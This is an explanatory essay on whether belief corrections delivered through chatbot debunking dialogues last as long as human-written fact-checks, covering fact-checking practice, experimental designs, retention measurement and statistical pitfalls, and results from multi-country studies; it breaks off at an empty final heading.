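# Whether corrections from language models last as long as human fact-checks

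## What is being compared when a chatbot's correction is set against a fact-check

A correction is a message meant to lower belief in a specific false claim. Fact-checking organisations write corrections for the public by researching a claim, reaching a verdict and publishing it with the evidence. Since 2024 researchers have also been testing debunking dialogues, in which a large language model (the sort of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) talks with someone who holds a false belief and argues against it. Anyone deciding whether to use a chatbot for this work will want to know whether its corrections last as long as the ones people write. The comparison needs care because a debunking dialogue differs from a fact-check in several ways besides having a machine author.

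### How people produce a fact-check

Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) for the Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations, of which 61.7% reported ten or fewer full-time employees. Fact-checkers are best known for analysing one specific claim and giving a verdict of true, false or something in between, a format that BECID's *How Latvian fact checkers work* (2025) describes as "classic".

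Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, follows the usual steps, starting with choosing a claim (Full Fact, 2025). One person follows senior politicians' morning broadcast interviews while colleagues on a rota go through newspapers, websites and social media. The charity's AI tools help to find claims that match ones the team has already checked. The staff find far more false claims than they can write about, so they favour those that come from prominent people, keep coming back or could do harm. One error, which they have seen well over 50 times, is confusing the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases. They leave out opinions because only factual claims can be checked.

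Next the checker works out what the claim means, including its hidden assumptions, because a correct figure can support a misleading point. According to Full Fact's *How we fact check*, staff then try to contact whoever made the claim to ask for the source and offer a right of reply. They look for primary sources such as data tables and legal documents, aim for at least two on the central point, and consult experts when they don't know enough themselves. Many organisations also sign up to the International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, which requires them to present the evidence that appears to support a claim as well as the evidence against it.

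Fact-checkers present their verdicts in different ways. FactCheckNI, in Northern Ireland, puts each claim into one of a fixed set of categories, including "mixture" for claims whose parts differ in accuracy. It never labels the people who made the claims. Full Fact summarises the claim and its own conclusion at the top of the article, then sets out the evidence. A second researcher reviews every article before publication, and the director may also read the politically sensitive ones. The article appears on the website and on social media, and partner outlets often republish it. If it turns out to be wrong, a signatory to the code has to correct it openly.

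In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey of fact-checkers, 72.3% of respondents named short video among the most effective formats for reaching new audiences, while 18.2% named long written reports. An experiment that gives people an article therefore tests only one of the formats in which the public sees fact-checks.

### What happens in a debunking dialogue

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used a procedure that other researchers have since adapted. Participants describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believe and the evidence or experiences that support it. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, condenses this into a short statement, and participants rate their belief in it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers exclude anyone who rates it below 50, since they have no belief to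 correct.

When the conversation starts, the model already has the participant's written reasons and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them out of the belief. Over three rounds, it responds to the particular evidence they gave and then to their replies. The exchange takes 8.4 minutes on average, and participants know they are talking to an AI. Afterwards they rate the same statement again. A comparison group has a three-round conversation about something unrelated.

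Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, built a different kind of chatbot, which questions users about genuine photographs that circulate with false captions. It asks in five steps whether the picture fits the caption, whether the caption fits the evidence, where the claim comes from, what the surrounding evidence shows, and what conclusion all this supports. It gives a verdict of true, false or misleading only at the end.

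A fact-checker begins with an open question. Staff at the American site Lead Stories, for example, first rewrite a claim as "Is it true that X?" and then look for the answer, according to the site's *How We Work*. In Costello and colleagues' design, the answer is set before the conversation begins, because the researchers instruct the model to argue against the participant's belief. A model under that instruction could be very persuasive even if its verdicts did not vary with the facts. Its replies also reach the participant in real time, without a second researcher reviewing them first.

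### Four differences inside "AI versus human"

A debunking dialogue with a chatbot differs from an ordinary fact-check in four ways at once. A model writes the replies, whereas people write the fact-check. The reader knows that an AI is speaking, rather than seeing the name of a fact-checking organisation. The dialogue is a conversation, while the fact-check is static text that cannot respond to the reader. The model also tailors its arguments to the reasons one person gave, while the fact-checker writes for everybody. If the dialogue does better or worse than the fact-check, the result alone is not enough to determine which of these differences is responsible.

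One example is the false claim that we use only 10% of our brain. Even simple tasks activate widespread brain networks, and the brain stays highly active at rest. It uses about 20% of the body's energy but makes up about 2% of its weight. A correction could be an unsigned page of about 600 words that sets out these facts.

To vary only the author, a researcher would have a psychologist and a language model each write such a page, then give each version, unsigned, to half the readers. Readers would not be told who wrote their page, so authorship could affect them only through the text's choice of facts, clarity and accuracy.

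Some experiments that seem to compare a chatbot with a human writer use machine-written text on both sides. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) compared a chatbot's debunking dialogue with a textbook-style passage on common psychology myths, including the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. A language model wrote the textbook passages too, to a target of 625 words, with three chapters from real textbooks as examples of the style. The researchers told the model to address each myth indirectly, without mentioning or refuting it. The passage on the brain does call the 10% claim a myth, but only in its last paragraph, whereas Full Fact would have put that conclusion at the top.

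Human fact-checks also vary in how much of the work people do. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their work, and 30.7% used AI for writing or editing. Of those that answered a question about disclosure, 40% tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check.

The source label is what readers are told about the author, and it may be false. Researchers can easily vary the label alone by printing "written by a neuroscientist" above half the copies of the page about the brain and "written by an AI system" above the rest, with the text unchanged. They can also vary it in conversation. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment in which nearly 1,000 participants talked with a model under different impressions of who was speaking. The drawback is that some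 of the labels have to be false. Costello and colleagues chose not to deceive anyone, so all their participants were given the same accurate label.

Format is harder to isolate. The facts about the brain could arrive as a page, or paragraph by paragraph in a chat window where the reader types something in between. For format to be the only change, the program would have to ignore whatever the reader typed, and that is barely a conversation. Once the program does respond, tailoring comes in along with the format. Researchers can still narrow the gap by choosing what to put on the other side:

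- Jaidka and colleagues used links to sources, a static explanation and a chatbot. Links offer little explanation and no exchange. The static text offers a full explanation and no exchange, so it is the closer match for the chatbot.
- *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) set a debunking dialogue against a static list of information and also against a dialogue on an irrelevant subject. The irrelevant dialogue shows how much of any change comes merely from chatting with a machine.

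A correction can be tailored without a conversation. Corbett and Tangen point out that one person may believe the 10% claim because of motivational anecdotes, and another because they misread statistics from brain imaging. Everyday evidence might persuade the first, while the second might need an explanation of how imaging works. A researcher could collect these reasons beforehand and give each person a different page. Corbett and Tangen cite an earlier study by Dersch and colleagues (2022) that did much the same, giving each educator a text that addressed their earlier answers.

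A dialogue can also adapt when its first argument fails. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) identifies responding to the specific reasons people give as the main contrast with static fact-checks. A human fact-checker could also write to believers one at a time, though a team of ten could not do this for very many of them.

The content of the conversation can also vary. In *Just the facts*, researchers divided 1,297 people among eight versions of a dialogue with GPT-4. According to Corbett and Tangen, one version had the model persuade without offering evidence, and another had it supply facts without trying to persuade. Designs like this can separate the effect of good evidence from the effect of determined persuasion.

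These distinctions matter to anyone planning a service. If tailoring produces most of the effect, an organisation might get much of the benefit from written answers sorted by readers' reasons for believing the claim, with a human editor checking each answer in advance. If the live exchange produces it, the organisation will need a chatbot or a large staff. If the source label produces it, the same text could succeed or fail depending on which organisation's name is on it.

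### Persuading now, lasting, and judging new claims

"It works" can also mean either that a correction persuades people immediately or that it still persuades them later. People who have just read about the brain's energy use may rate the 10% claim lower than people who read nothing about it. That difference is the immediate effect, and the difference days, weeks or months later is the delayed effect. Fact-checkers have long cared about both. Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021) describes a trial meant to find out whether fact-checks change minds and whether the change lasts, so the organisers went back to the same people about two weeks later.

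A correction's immediate effect does not show whether it will last. Suppose a woman rates her belief in the 10% claim at 90 out of 100, then drops to 50 after reading the correction. Two months later she is back up to 85. A study that ended on the day she read the correction would have counted it as a success.

Someone who permanently stops believing that people use only 10% of their brains may still accept another myth, that children learn best when teaching matches their "learning style". Jaidka and colleagues distinguish "object-level learning", in which a person revises a belief about the claim in front of them, from "metalearning", in which they learn the checking procedure and can use it unaided. To test for metalearning, researchers have to remove the chatbot and present claims that did not come up in the conversation.

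The main outcome to compare is discernment, meaning how much more accurate a person rates true claims than false ones. Measuring it requires including true claims in the test. Corbett and Tangen's questionnaire has only misconceptions, 16 of them, which suits their question of whether doubt about one myth spreads to others. But someone who had become suspicious of everything would also do well on it. Human fact-checks risk creating that general suspicion too. Lead Stories rarely publishes a fact-check to confirm that something is true, and a regular reader of such a site might learn to expect "false".

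Much of the disagreement about chatbots arises because researchers are answering different questions. Optimists start from Costello and colleagues' finding that belief in a chosen conspiracy theory fell by about 20% and stayed down for two months. They credit the evidence that the model matched to each believer's reasons. *Science* flagged the article in 2026 over inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern*), but Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data archive, posted that September, gives the same two figures. Jaidka and colleagues are more doubtful because they think a warm, confident conversation leads people to trust the verdict without practising how to reach it, so little may remain once the chatbot is gone.

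The two studies also used different claims and comparison groups. Costello and colleagues studied conspiracy theories that people already believed, and compared their dialogue with a chat about an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs or cats make better pets. Jaidka and colleagues studied miscaptioned photographs, compared their chatbot with written explanations, and tested whether people could judge claims without help a week later.

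## How to measure whether a correction lasts

To test how long a correction lasts, researchers first ask people to rate, usually from 0 to 100, how strongly they believe a claim, such as the myth that we use only 10% of our brains. They then randomly assign each person to receive the correction or to be in a control group. Everyone rates the claim again immediately afterwards, and once more days, weeks or months later. The researchers compare the two groups' ratings both times.

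Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, in stubbornness as well as in age and politics. The control group has to answer at every wave because beliefs also change without a correction, as they might after someone watches a documentary about the brain. In trials that admit only people who rate a false claim above 50, some participants also gave an unusually high answer that day and will give a lower one next time, whatever they read in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

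The later rating should also be of the belief that was corrected. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, the dialogues addressed theories about the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The follow-up surveys covered a second attempt on Trump, a church shooting in Michigan and conspiracy theories in general, so the answers can't show how much of the original correction remained.

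### Retention

Retention is the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect. Write C for the control group's average rating and T for the corrected group's, with 1 for the rating right after the correction and 2 for the later one. If both groups started at the same level:

retention = (C₂ − T₂) ÷ (C₁ − T₁)

In this invented example, the control group drifts:

| Average belief in the 10% claim | Before | Right after | Two months later |
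|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected group | 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Control group | 80 | 78 | 70 |
| Difference | 0 | 18 | 6 |

Measured against the control group, the correction's effect shrank from 18 points to 6 over two months, so retention is 33%. Using the corrected group alone would put retention at 80%, because belief in that group fell by 20 points and was still 16 points down two months later. But belief in the control group had also fallen by 10 points by then, without any correction. Rising belief can have the opposite effect and hide a correction that lasted. If the myth had gone viral and the control group had ended at 90, a corrected group that had climbed back to 75 would still be 15 points lower than the control group.

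A retention figure should state how much time had passed when it was measured. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o about British politics remained after one month, and comparing that with a figure for one week would be unfair. Corbett and Tangen asked for ratings after both 10 days and two months, which gives a better idea of how the effect changed in between.

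Researchers should also calculate the immediate and delayed effects from the same people, since those who return may have responded differently from those who don't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did this when it re-surveyed people 5 to 10 months after an AI or a human had tried to change their attitudes. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI clearly left the larger effect, but a correction that starts out stronger can stay ahead without fading more slowly. It is much less certain that the AI also retained a larger share of its initial effect. Allowing for the error in the delayed effects alone, the share retained could be anywhere from about 3% to 26% for the AI and from below zero to 26% for the humans.

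### When a difference stops being significant

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that the data do not rule out by the same standard.

An effect that was significant on the first day and not significant a month later has not necessarily decayed. *the difference* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives an example in which two experiments produce estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 10. Only the first estimate is significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14.1, so it could easily be chance. A later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019),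 points out that even p = 0.005 and p = 0.2 could plausibly come from two runs of the same experiment.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a model argue for one candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and surveyed participants again more than a month later. The estimated effects on candidate preference and likelihood of voting were then 26% to 42% of their original size, but none differed significantly from zero. Anyone reading only the p-values would have concluded that no effect remained.

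To test for decay, researchers need to estimate how much a correction's effect changes over time. Jaidka and colleagues subtracted the control group's change between the two waves from each corrected group's change, which is called a difference-in-differences estimate.

The same mistake can make two corrections appear to converge. At two months, Corbett and Tangen's dialogue group believed the myths 8.11 points less than the group that had read a textbook passage, with a confidence interval from 17.3 points less to 1.12 points more. The p-value was about 0.10, evidently after an adjustment for comparing three groups, since the reported test statistic alone would give about 0.04. Corbett and Tangen wrote that the two treatments had "converged somewhat", but the interval is wide enough to include a large lasting advantage for dialogue. To show convergence, they would need to show that the gap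 had narrowed by more than chance could explain.

Showing that two corrections last equally well requires a different test. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers first decide how small a difference would be negligible. If they choose five points, they can call the corrections equivalent when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5, a criterion that Corbett and Tangen's result would not meet.

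### How many people a follow-up needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if the true effect has a particular size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing two groups at the usual 5% threshold. It is easiest to use with Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

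people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

A trial needs about 550 people per group to detect an effect of d = 0.17, and about 1,600 per group for d = 0.10. These are small effects. *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes*, from the CBU statistics Wiki, lists 0.2 as "small" and gives a required sample of 402 per group. These are the numbers of people who must complete the follow-up. If a quarter drop out, a trial that needs 1,600 per group at the end has to start with more than 2,100 per group.

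Detecting an immediate effect of 0.3 takes about 180 people per group, but if only a third of that effect remains at follow-up, detecting it takes nine times as many, because the rule squares d. Researchers have to guess how much will remain before they run the study, and the sample size depends heavily on the guess. *Sample size calculations* applied the rule to a range of plausible assumptions about a blood pressure treatment and got answers from 75 to 4,624 people per group. Adjusting for the baseline rating reduces the number required, by roughly half if baseline and later ratings correlate at 0.7.

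Jaidka and colleagues matched 2,142 people across their two waves, or about 535 in each of four groups. By Lehr's rule, groups of that size are large enough to detect an effect of about 0.17. Their chatbot's immediate advantage in discernment was 0.097. Even if that full advantage had lasted, a simple comparison of two such groups would have detected it only about a third of the time.

Researchers should calculate power before the experiment. After an unclear result, they sometimes calculate it from the effect they observed and report it as "achieved" or "observed" power, hoping to learn whether there was no effect or the study was too small to detect it. Hoenig and Heisey show that this number depends entirely on the p-value. A result right at p = 0.05 always has observed power of about 50%, and a less significant result has less. The University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations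 Are Not Useful* makes the same objection in plainer terms.

Jaidka and colleagues report 49% achieved power for a comparison with p = 0.052, which is what the p-value implies. The 92% power they report for a comparison with p below 0.001 adds no evidence to the small p-value, though they treat it as a sign that the finding is not "lucky noise".

A confidence interval is more useful than a power calculation for judging how large a difference could be. In *Just the facts*, a single tailored message reduced belief by about 2.9 points less than a full dialogue, with a 95% confidence interval that goes up to 6.1 points. The real gap could therefore be larger than 4.6 points, the size the comparison had 80% power to detect.

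### People who drop out

Participants seem more likely to quit an argument with a chatbot than a page of facts. In the experiment run after the attempt on Trump's life, 32 people quit during the debunking dialogue, 3 quit the dialogue on an irrelevant subject, and nobody quit the list of facts. The debunking group was twice as large as each of the others, but that does not explain the gap. If the people who quit were the ones the chatbot irritated, the results from those who stayed would overstate how persuasive it was.

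One remedy is to include dropouts in the analysis and assume that their belief did not change. *Just the facts* did this for 26 people who started a chat but didn't finish it. The full dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points relative to control, and the single message lowered it by 10.3. This assumption is cautious but not the worst case, because someone who left annoyed may have come to believe the theory more firmly. The method also requires a baseline rating of the same belief, which the follow-up to the Kirk experiment lacked.

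For that follow-up, the researchers used earlier ratings and demographics to estimate each person's probability of returning, then gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who had stayed away. If only half of the young participants came back, for example, each one who did would count twice. The weighting reduced the estimated effect on general conspiracy beliefs from 3.3 points to 2.3, but it can only correct for characteristics the researchers measured.

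Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, require fewer assumptions. In the Kirk follow-up, 85.7% of the debunking group returned, compared with 81.6% of the others. To even this out, researchers remove about 5% of the debunking group's returners and calculate the effect twice, once without those who gave the highest ratings and once without those who gave the lowest. The effect lies between the two results. Here, the reduction in general conspiracy beliefs was between 1.1 and 5.7 points, but the range included zero once the researchers allowed for sampling error. The method still assumes that the dialogue didn't make some people more willing to return and others less willing.

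Even when groups return at similar rates, the results can be biased, because different kinds of people may return in each group. On a question about whether there had been a cover-up of the Kirk assassination, people in the debunking group who later came back had been somewhat less conspiratorial right after the dialogue than those who did not. In the control groups, the people who came back had been more conspiratorial than those who did not. Both patterns would make the dialogue look more effective at follow-up than it was. Corbett and Tangen restricted their long-term analysis to people who had completed all four ratings, so their retention results apply only to those participants.

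### Seeing a claim twice, and trying to please

Asking people about a belief several times can affect their answers. They may remember their previous rating and repeat it to be consistent, or a claim may seem more plausible because it has become familiar. Comparing them with a control group that is asked about the same claims at the same times should remove most of this effect.

Jaidka and colleagues checked for such effects by separating claims that participants had already seen in the first wave from new ones. Relative to control, all three corrected groups in the United States gained roughly half a point on a five-point scale for the repeated claims and showed no clear gain for the new ones. The researchers attribute the gain to repetition, but the control group had also seen its claims before, so an effect of repetition alone should have disappeared in the comparison. Participants may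 instead have remembered the specific corrections, which would be an ordinary lasting effect. Reporting repeated and new claims separately lets readers consider both explanations.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Costello, Rabb and colleagues, who ran the Trump and Kirk experiments, cite earlier work that found little of this in anonymous online studies. They add that participants are unlikely to remember what the researchers wanted a month or two later. If so, any such bias would inflate the immediate effect more than the delayed one, making retention look too low. Suppose 3 points of a 10-point immediate effect come from participants trying to please the researchers, and the delayed effect is 4 points, all of it real. Measured retention is 40%, but 57% of the real change has lasted.

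Small differences in procedure can encourage this sort of compliance. Before the immediate ratings, Jaidka and colleagues told the corrected groups that they had seen "many true and false news" items. That reminder could make people more suspicious regardless of what they had learned from the correction.

### The persistence coefficient

Since delayed effects are small and follow-up samples shrink, Lin and colleagues used another method, which Costello, Rabb and colleagues adopted for the Kirk follow-up. Call a person's rating before treatment t₀, the rating right after it t₁ and the later rating t₂. The researchers fit this equation across all participants:

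t₂ − t₀ = b₀ + b₁(t₁ − t₀) + b₂t₀

The persistence coefficient is b₁. If b₁ is 1, people who changed by 20 points during the experiment were still, on average, 20 points further from where they started than similar people who had not changed. If it is 0, the immediate change had no relation to where people ended up.

The method is attractive for its statistical power. Lin and colleagues tested it on artificial data, using 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and true persistence. The coefficient was significant in 339 of them, and the ordinary comparison between groups at follow-up in only 163. On average, the coefficient also recovered the persistence built into the data. However, the treatment caused all of the change between the first two ratings in those simulations, while real people also change their answers because they are careless or unsure where to put themselves on the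 scale.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a conversation but could not randomly assign how much each person changed, so something other than the treatment may affect both the immediate and the later rating. Both teams acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely because the first two ratings are only minutes apart. Costello, Rabb and colleagues still call their estimates for later conspiracy beliefs (12% and 19%) only suggestive.

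Ordinary inconsistency in people's answers can produce a positive coefficient even when no belief has changed. If a control group's beliefs stay the same but their answers vary so that any two of the three ratings correlate at 0.8, the equation still gives a coefficient of 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44, because t₁ is a second reading of a stable belief and so helps to predict t₂. A coefficient of a third is therefore weak evidence that a correction lasted, unless the researchers can show that inconsistent answers did not produce it. In the Kirk follow-up, the coefficient did not differ significantly between the debunking and control groups. The researchers had expected this because they thought changes persist to some extent whatever caused them, but inconsistent answers would give the same pattern.

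In Lin and colleagues' election experiment, the coefficient for candidate preference was 0.34, or 0.25 if they assumed that the 16% of participants who did not return had gone back to their original view. In the comparison based on random assignment, 26% of the original effect remained. Only this estimate has a causal interpretation, but it is too imprecise to exclude zero.

### Belief, discernment, sharing and behaviour

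Retention also depends on what researchers measure. The simplest outcome is belief in one false claim. Another is discernment, which researchers commonly calculate by subtracting a person's average rating of false claims from their average rating of true ones. Suppose someone rates true claims at 70 and false ones at 40 before a correction, then 55 and 25 afterwards. Belief in the false claims has fallen by 15 points, but so has belief in the true ones, so discernment is still 30.

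Jaidka and colleagues score discernment differently. Participants rate how truthful and how fake each item seems, from 1 to 5. The researchers reverse whichever rating should be low for that item, average the two, and then average across items. This cancels out blanket suspicion only if there are as many true items as false ones. With five false items and one true one, a person who rates everything completely fake would score 4.3 out of 5. Jaidka and colleagues describe their six items as "fake news" in one passage and as either true or false in another, so it is hard to know how much blanket suspicion could have raised participants' scores.

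Willingness to share a claim can change separately from belief. In one study, all three corrections reduced people's stated willingness to share false claims by about the same amount (d of 0.11 to 0.12), although their effects on discernment ranged from 0.02 to 0.10. The sharing question covered only false items, so anyone who became less willing to share everything, true or false, would count as an improvement.

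Stated willingness and stated likelihood of voting are both intentions, and people do not always do what they say they will. A referee made this point in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), noting that the study had not measured turnout or donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did measure real donations, in an experiment comparing an AI with professional charity canvassers. For a correction, the closest equivalent would be a record of whether people later posted the false claim, which Jaidka and colleagues list among the data they lacked.

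## How long human fact-checks last in different countries

Human fact-checks usually lower belief in a false claim immediately, but estimates of how much of that effect remains after two weeks range from almost none to about 40%. These estimates are the benchmark for chatbot corrections, so it matters whether they differ because the effects of some fact-checks fade faster or because researchers measured them differently.

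Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, are clear only about the immediate effect of corrections. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, describe one by Chan and colleagues (2017) that pooled 52 treatments from 20 studies and found that corrections make beliefs more accurate. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports that the vast majority of experiments measure beliefs only right after the correction. Only a few have questioned the same people again later.

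### Similar effects in four countries

For *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Their partners included Chequeado in Argentina, Africa Check in Nigeria and South Africa, and Full Fact in the UK (George Washington University, *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation*). Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks, including the same two in all four countries, one about salt water killing COVID-19 and the other about "global cooling" (George Washington University, *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*).

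The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, about 15% of the four-point range between its ends. Exposure to the claims had raised belief by less than 0.07 points. The results varied surprisingly little between the four countries, which differ greatly in education, wealth and ethnic make-up.

Porter and Wood questioned participants in three of the countries again more than two weeks later. Coppock and colleagues, including Porter and Wood, report that 40% of the original effect remained on average. The researchers could still detect an effect for 11 of 17 claims but not for the other six, so the average probably combines corrections that lasted well with some that hardly lasted at all.

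### Vaccine claims in ten countries

*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) surveyed 10,600 people in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa and the United States. Each person rated three false claims. Two were the same in every country: that the Gates Foundation profits from distributing vaccines, and that mRNA vaccines modify DNA. The third was a local claim, which in France was that vaccinated people are more contagious than unvaccinated people.

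For each claim, participants saw nothing, the false claim alone, or the false claim followed by a fact-check. The fact-checks made beliefs 0.16 points more accurate on a four-point scale, while the false claims alone made them 0.09 points less accurate. The researchers found no effect on people's willingness to be vaccinated.

At the end of the first survey, the researchers gave a fact-check to everyone who had seen a false claim uncorrected, so two weeks later the only control group left was the people who had seen nothing. Compared with them, the immediate effect was 0.08 points rather than the headline 0.16, because the fact-check first had to undo the harm done by the false claim. After two weeks, the effect was 0.03 points (p = 0.06), or 39% of the immediate effect before rounding. The 0.03 and 0.16 figures use different control groups, so their ratio of 19% does not measure how much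 of the effect lasted.

These figures come from seven countries because the researchers could not recontact people in Nigeria, Peru or South Africa. Effects varied more between countries than in the four-country study. The strength of a country's response to the shared fact-checks did not predict its response to the local one, so it is hard to call any country generally receptive to corrections.

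### A corrected figure from the 2020 US election

In the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign, Coppock and colleagues tested 21 widely shared pieces of misinformation and PolitiFact's fact-checks of them. On average, each false claim had first appeared online only 13 days before it was tested. Participants rated how accurate each claim was and how confident they felt, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The misinformation raised belief in the claims by 4.3 points, and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5.

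*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* puts retention at 48.9% after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks. The published article's figures of 66% and 50% were wrong because they came from an earlier version of the analysis. The one-week figure is still distinguishable from zero, but the later one no longer is, with a 95% confidence interval from −7% to 76%.

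A copy-and-paste error had hidden this problem. The code for analysing the third survey used beliefs from the second survey, when more of the effect remained. Only six claims were included in a third survey. Fact-checks of five of them had a measurable effect at the start, and only one still did more than two weeks later. The effect of that fact-check, on whether Donald Trump had said "Good" about children's separation from their parents, had barely shrunk. The average of 34.3% therefore does not describe any of the six well.

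### COVID-19 myths that returned within weeks

Coppock and colleagues mention one study with a contrary result, in which fact-checks about COVID-19 had no detectable effect in the United States or Great Britain by the next survey. The fact-checks addressed four false claims: that hydroxychloroquine cures or prevents the disease, that antibiotics do, that the Chinese government made the virus as a bioweapon, and that a group funded by Bill Gates patented it.

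The researchers randomly assigned people to read four articles adapted from fact-checkers' work or four on unrelated subjects. In the next survey they randomly assigned everyone again, so some people read the fact-checks twice, some once and some never. Two further experiments in Canada measured only the immediate effect.

On a four-point scale, belief in the four claims fell by 0.23 points in the United States, 0.25 in Great Britain, and 0.17 and 0.14 in the two Canadian samples. The researchers could no longer detect an effect at the next survey, about five weeks later in the United States and two months later in Great Britain. Reading the fact-checks a second time did not make them work better, and a final American survey seven months after the second round found no consistent effect.

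The null result is stronger in the United States than in Great Britain. The researchers used equivalence tests to see how large a lasting effect they could rule out. In the United States, they ruled out any remaining reduction above 0.055 points, which is 24% of the immediate effect. In Great Britain, they could rule out only reductions above 0.087 points, or 35%.

The British interval ran from 0.087 to 0.006 points below the control group, which weakly suggests a small lasting effect. Its midpoint is about 19% of the immediate effect. If this is a 90% interval, as is normal for equivalence tests, the p-value would be about 0.06, the same as in the ten-country vaccine study. Porter and colleagues thought readers might take their result as weak, inconclusive evidence that fact-checks last, whereas the COVID-19 researchers reported that their fact-checks did not last.

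The fact-checks also lowered belief in a related claim they had not addressed, that the Chinese government was covering up a laboratory leak, by between 0.19 and 0.44 points. Most experts rejected the leak theory when the researchers designed the study, but later reports made it more plausible, and the question remains unresolved.

### Two more studies with little left after two weeks

During the 2017 British general election, Horvath, Stevens and colleagues tested a claim that an influx of EU migrants had put the National Health Service under "unprecedented pressure" (*Correcting campaign misinformation*, 2024). They used an edited fact-check by Full Fact, which estimated the extra cost of EU immigration at £160 million. New technology and better standards of care had added about ten times as much, and inflation and rising wages eighteen times as much.

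Horvath and colleagues tested corrections that replace a false explanation with a better one, an approach that a meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy (2018) had found effective. They attributed the same text to *The Guardian*, *The Daily Telegraph* or an independent fact-checking organisation. Beliefs became between 0.19 and 0.30 points more accurate on a five-point scale. An average of 16 days later, the differences from the control group were between −0.02 and 0.06 points, and the researchers concluded that the effects had not lasted.

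With 1,841 people in four groups, though, the study could easily have missed a modest lasting effect. The *Telegraph* version's effect started at 0.30 points, so if 40% of it had lasted, as in Porter and Wood's experiments, 0.12 would remain. The follow-up estimate was 0.06 with a standard error of 0.07, so anything up to about 0.20 is plausible. The estimates for the other two versions are just as uncertain. The results are therefore compatible with both no lasting effect and 40% retention.

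*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) provides better evidence that the effects of fact-checks fade quickly. Its two experiments had 6,983 participants in total. In the first, Americans read PolitiFact's verdicts on true and false claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley (claims described in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts*). They rated the claims immediately and again two weeks later, when most of the effect had gone.

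The second experiment used two misleading claims, one that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police and one that Donald Trump was planning Medicare cuts. The researchers varied the delay before the follow-up as part of the experiment. When participants choose when to reply, those who answer promptly may differ from those who answer late, perhaps by being more interested in politics, and that difference can look like a fading effect. Chae and colleagues found that the effect of the corrections weakened after about five to seven days, which fits the estimate from the 2020 election that about half was left after a week.

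They also looked for belief echoes, meaning damage to someone's reputation that persists after people accept that the accusation was false. They found no lasting ones.

### Short corrections by other users

Most people who see a correction on social media do not read a whole article. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested brief comments beneath false Facebook posts about COVID-19, with 1,000 participants in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Some saw the posts without corrections, some saw another user's comments saying a post was false, and some saw the same comments with a preview of a news organisation's fact-check.

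On a four-point scale, comments with a link reduced belief by 0.16 points in India, 0.10 in Brazil and 0.07 in the United Kingdom. Without a link, the reductions were 0.08, 0.08 and 0.01, respectively. Only the 0.16-point reduction in India was statistically significant. Adding a link made no significant difference in any country.

British participants barely believed the false posts before seeing the corrections, so their belief could not fall much. The posts also differed from country to country, and the differences in results between countries were not statistically significant. These figures are therefore not good evidence that Indians are easier to correct than Britons.

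Altay and colleagues did not measure belief again later, and doing so would have required a very large sample. If a comment lowers belief by 0.10 points and 40% of that effect survives, a follow-up would have to detect a difference of 0.04 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, that would take 10,000 people in each group by Lehr's rule.

### Why the estimates differ

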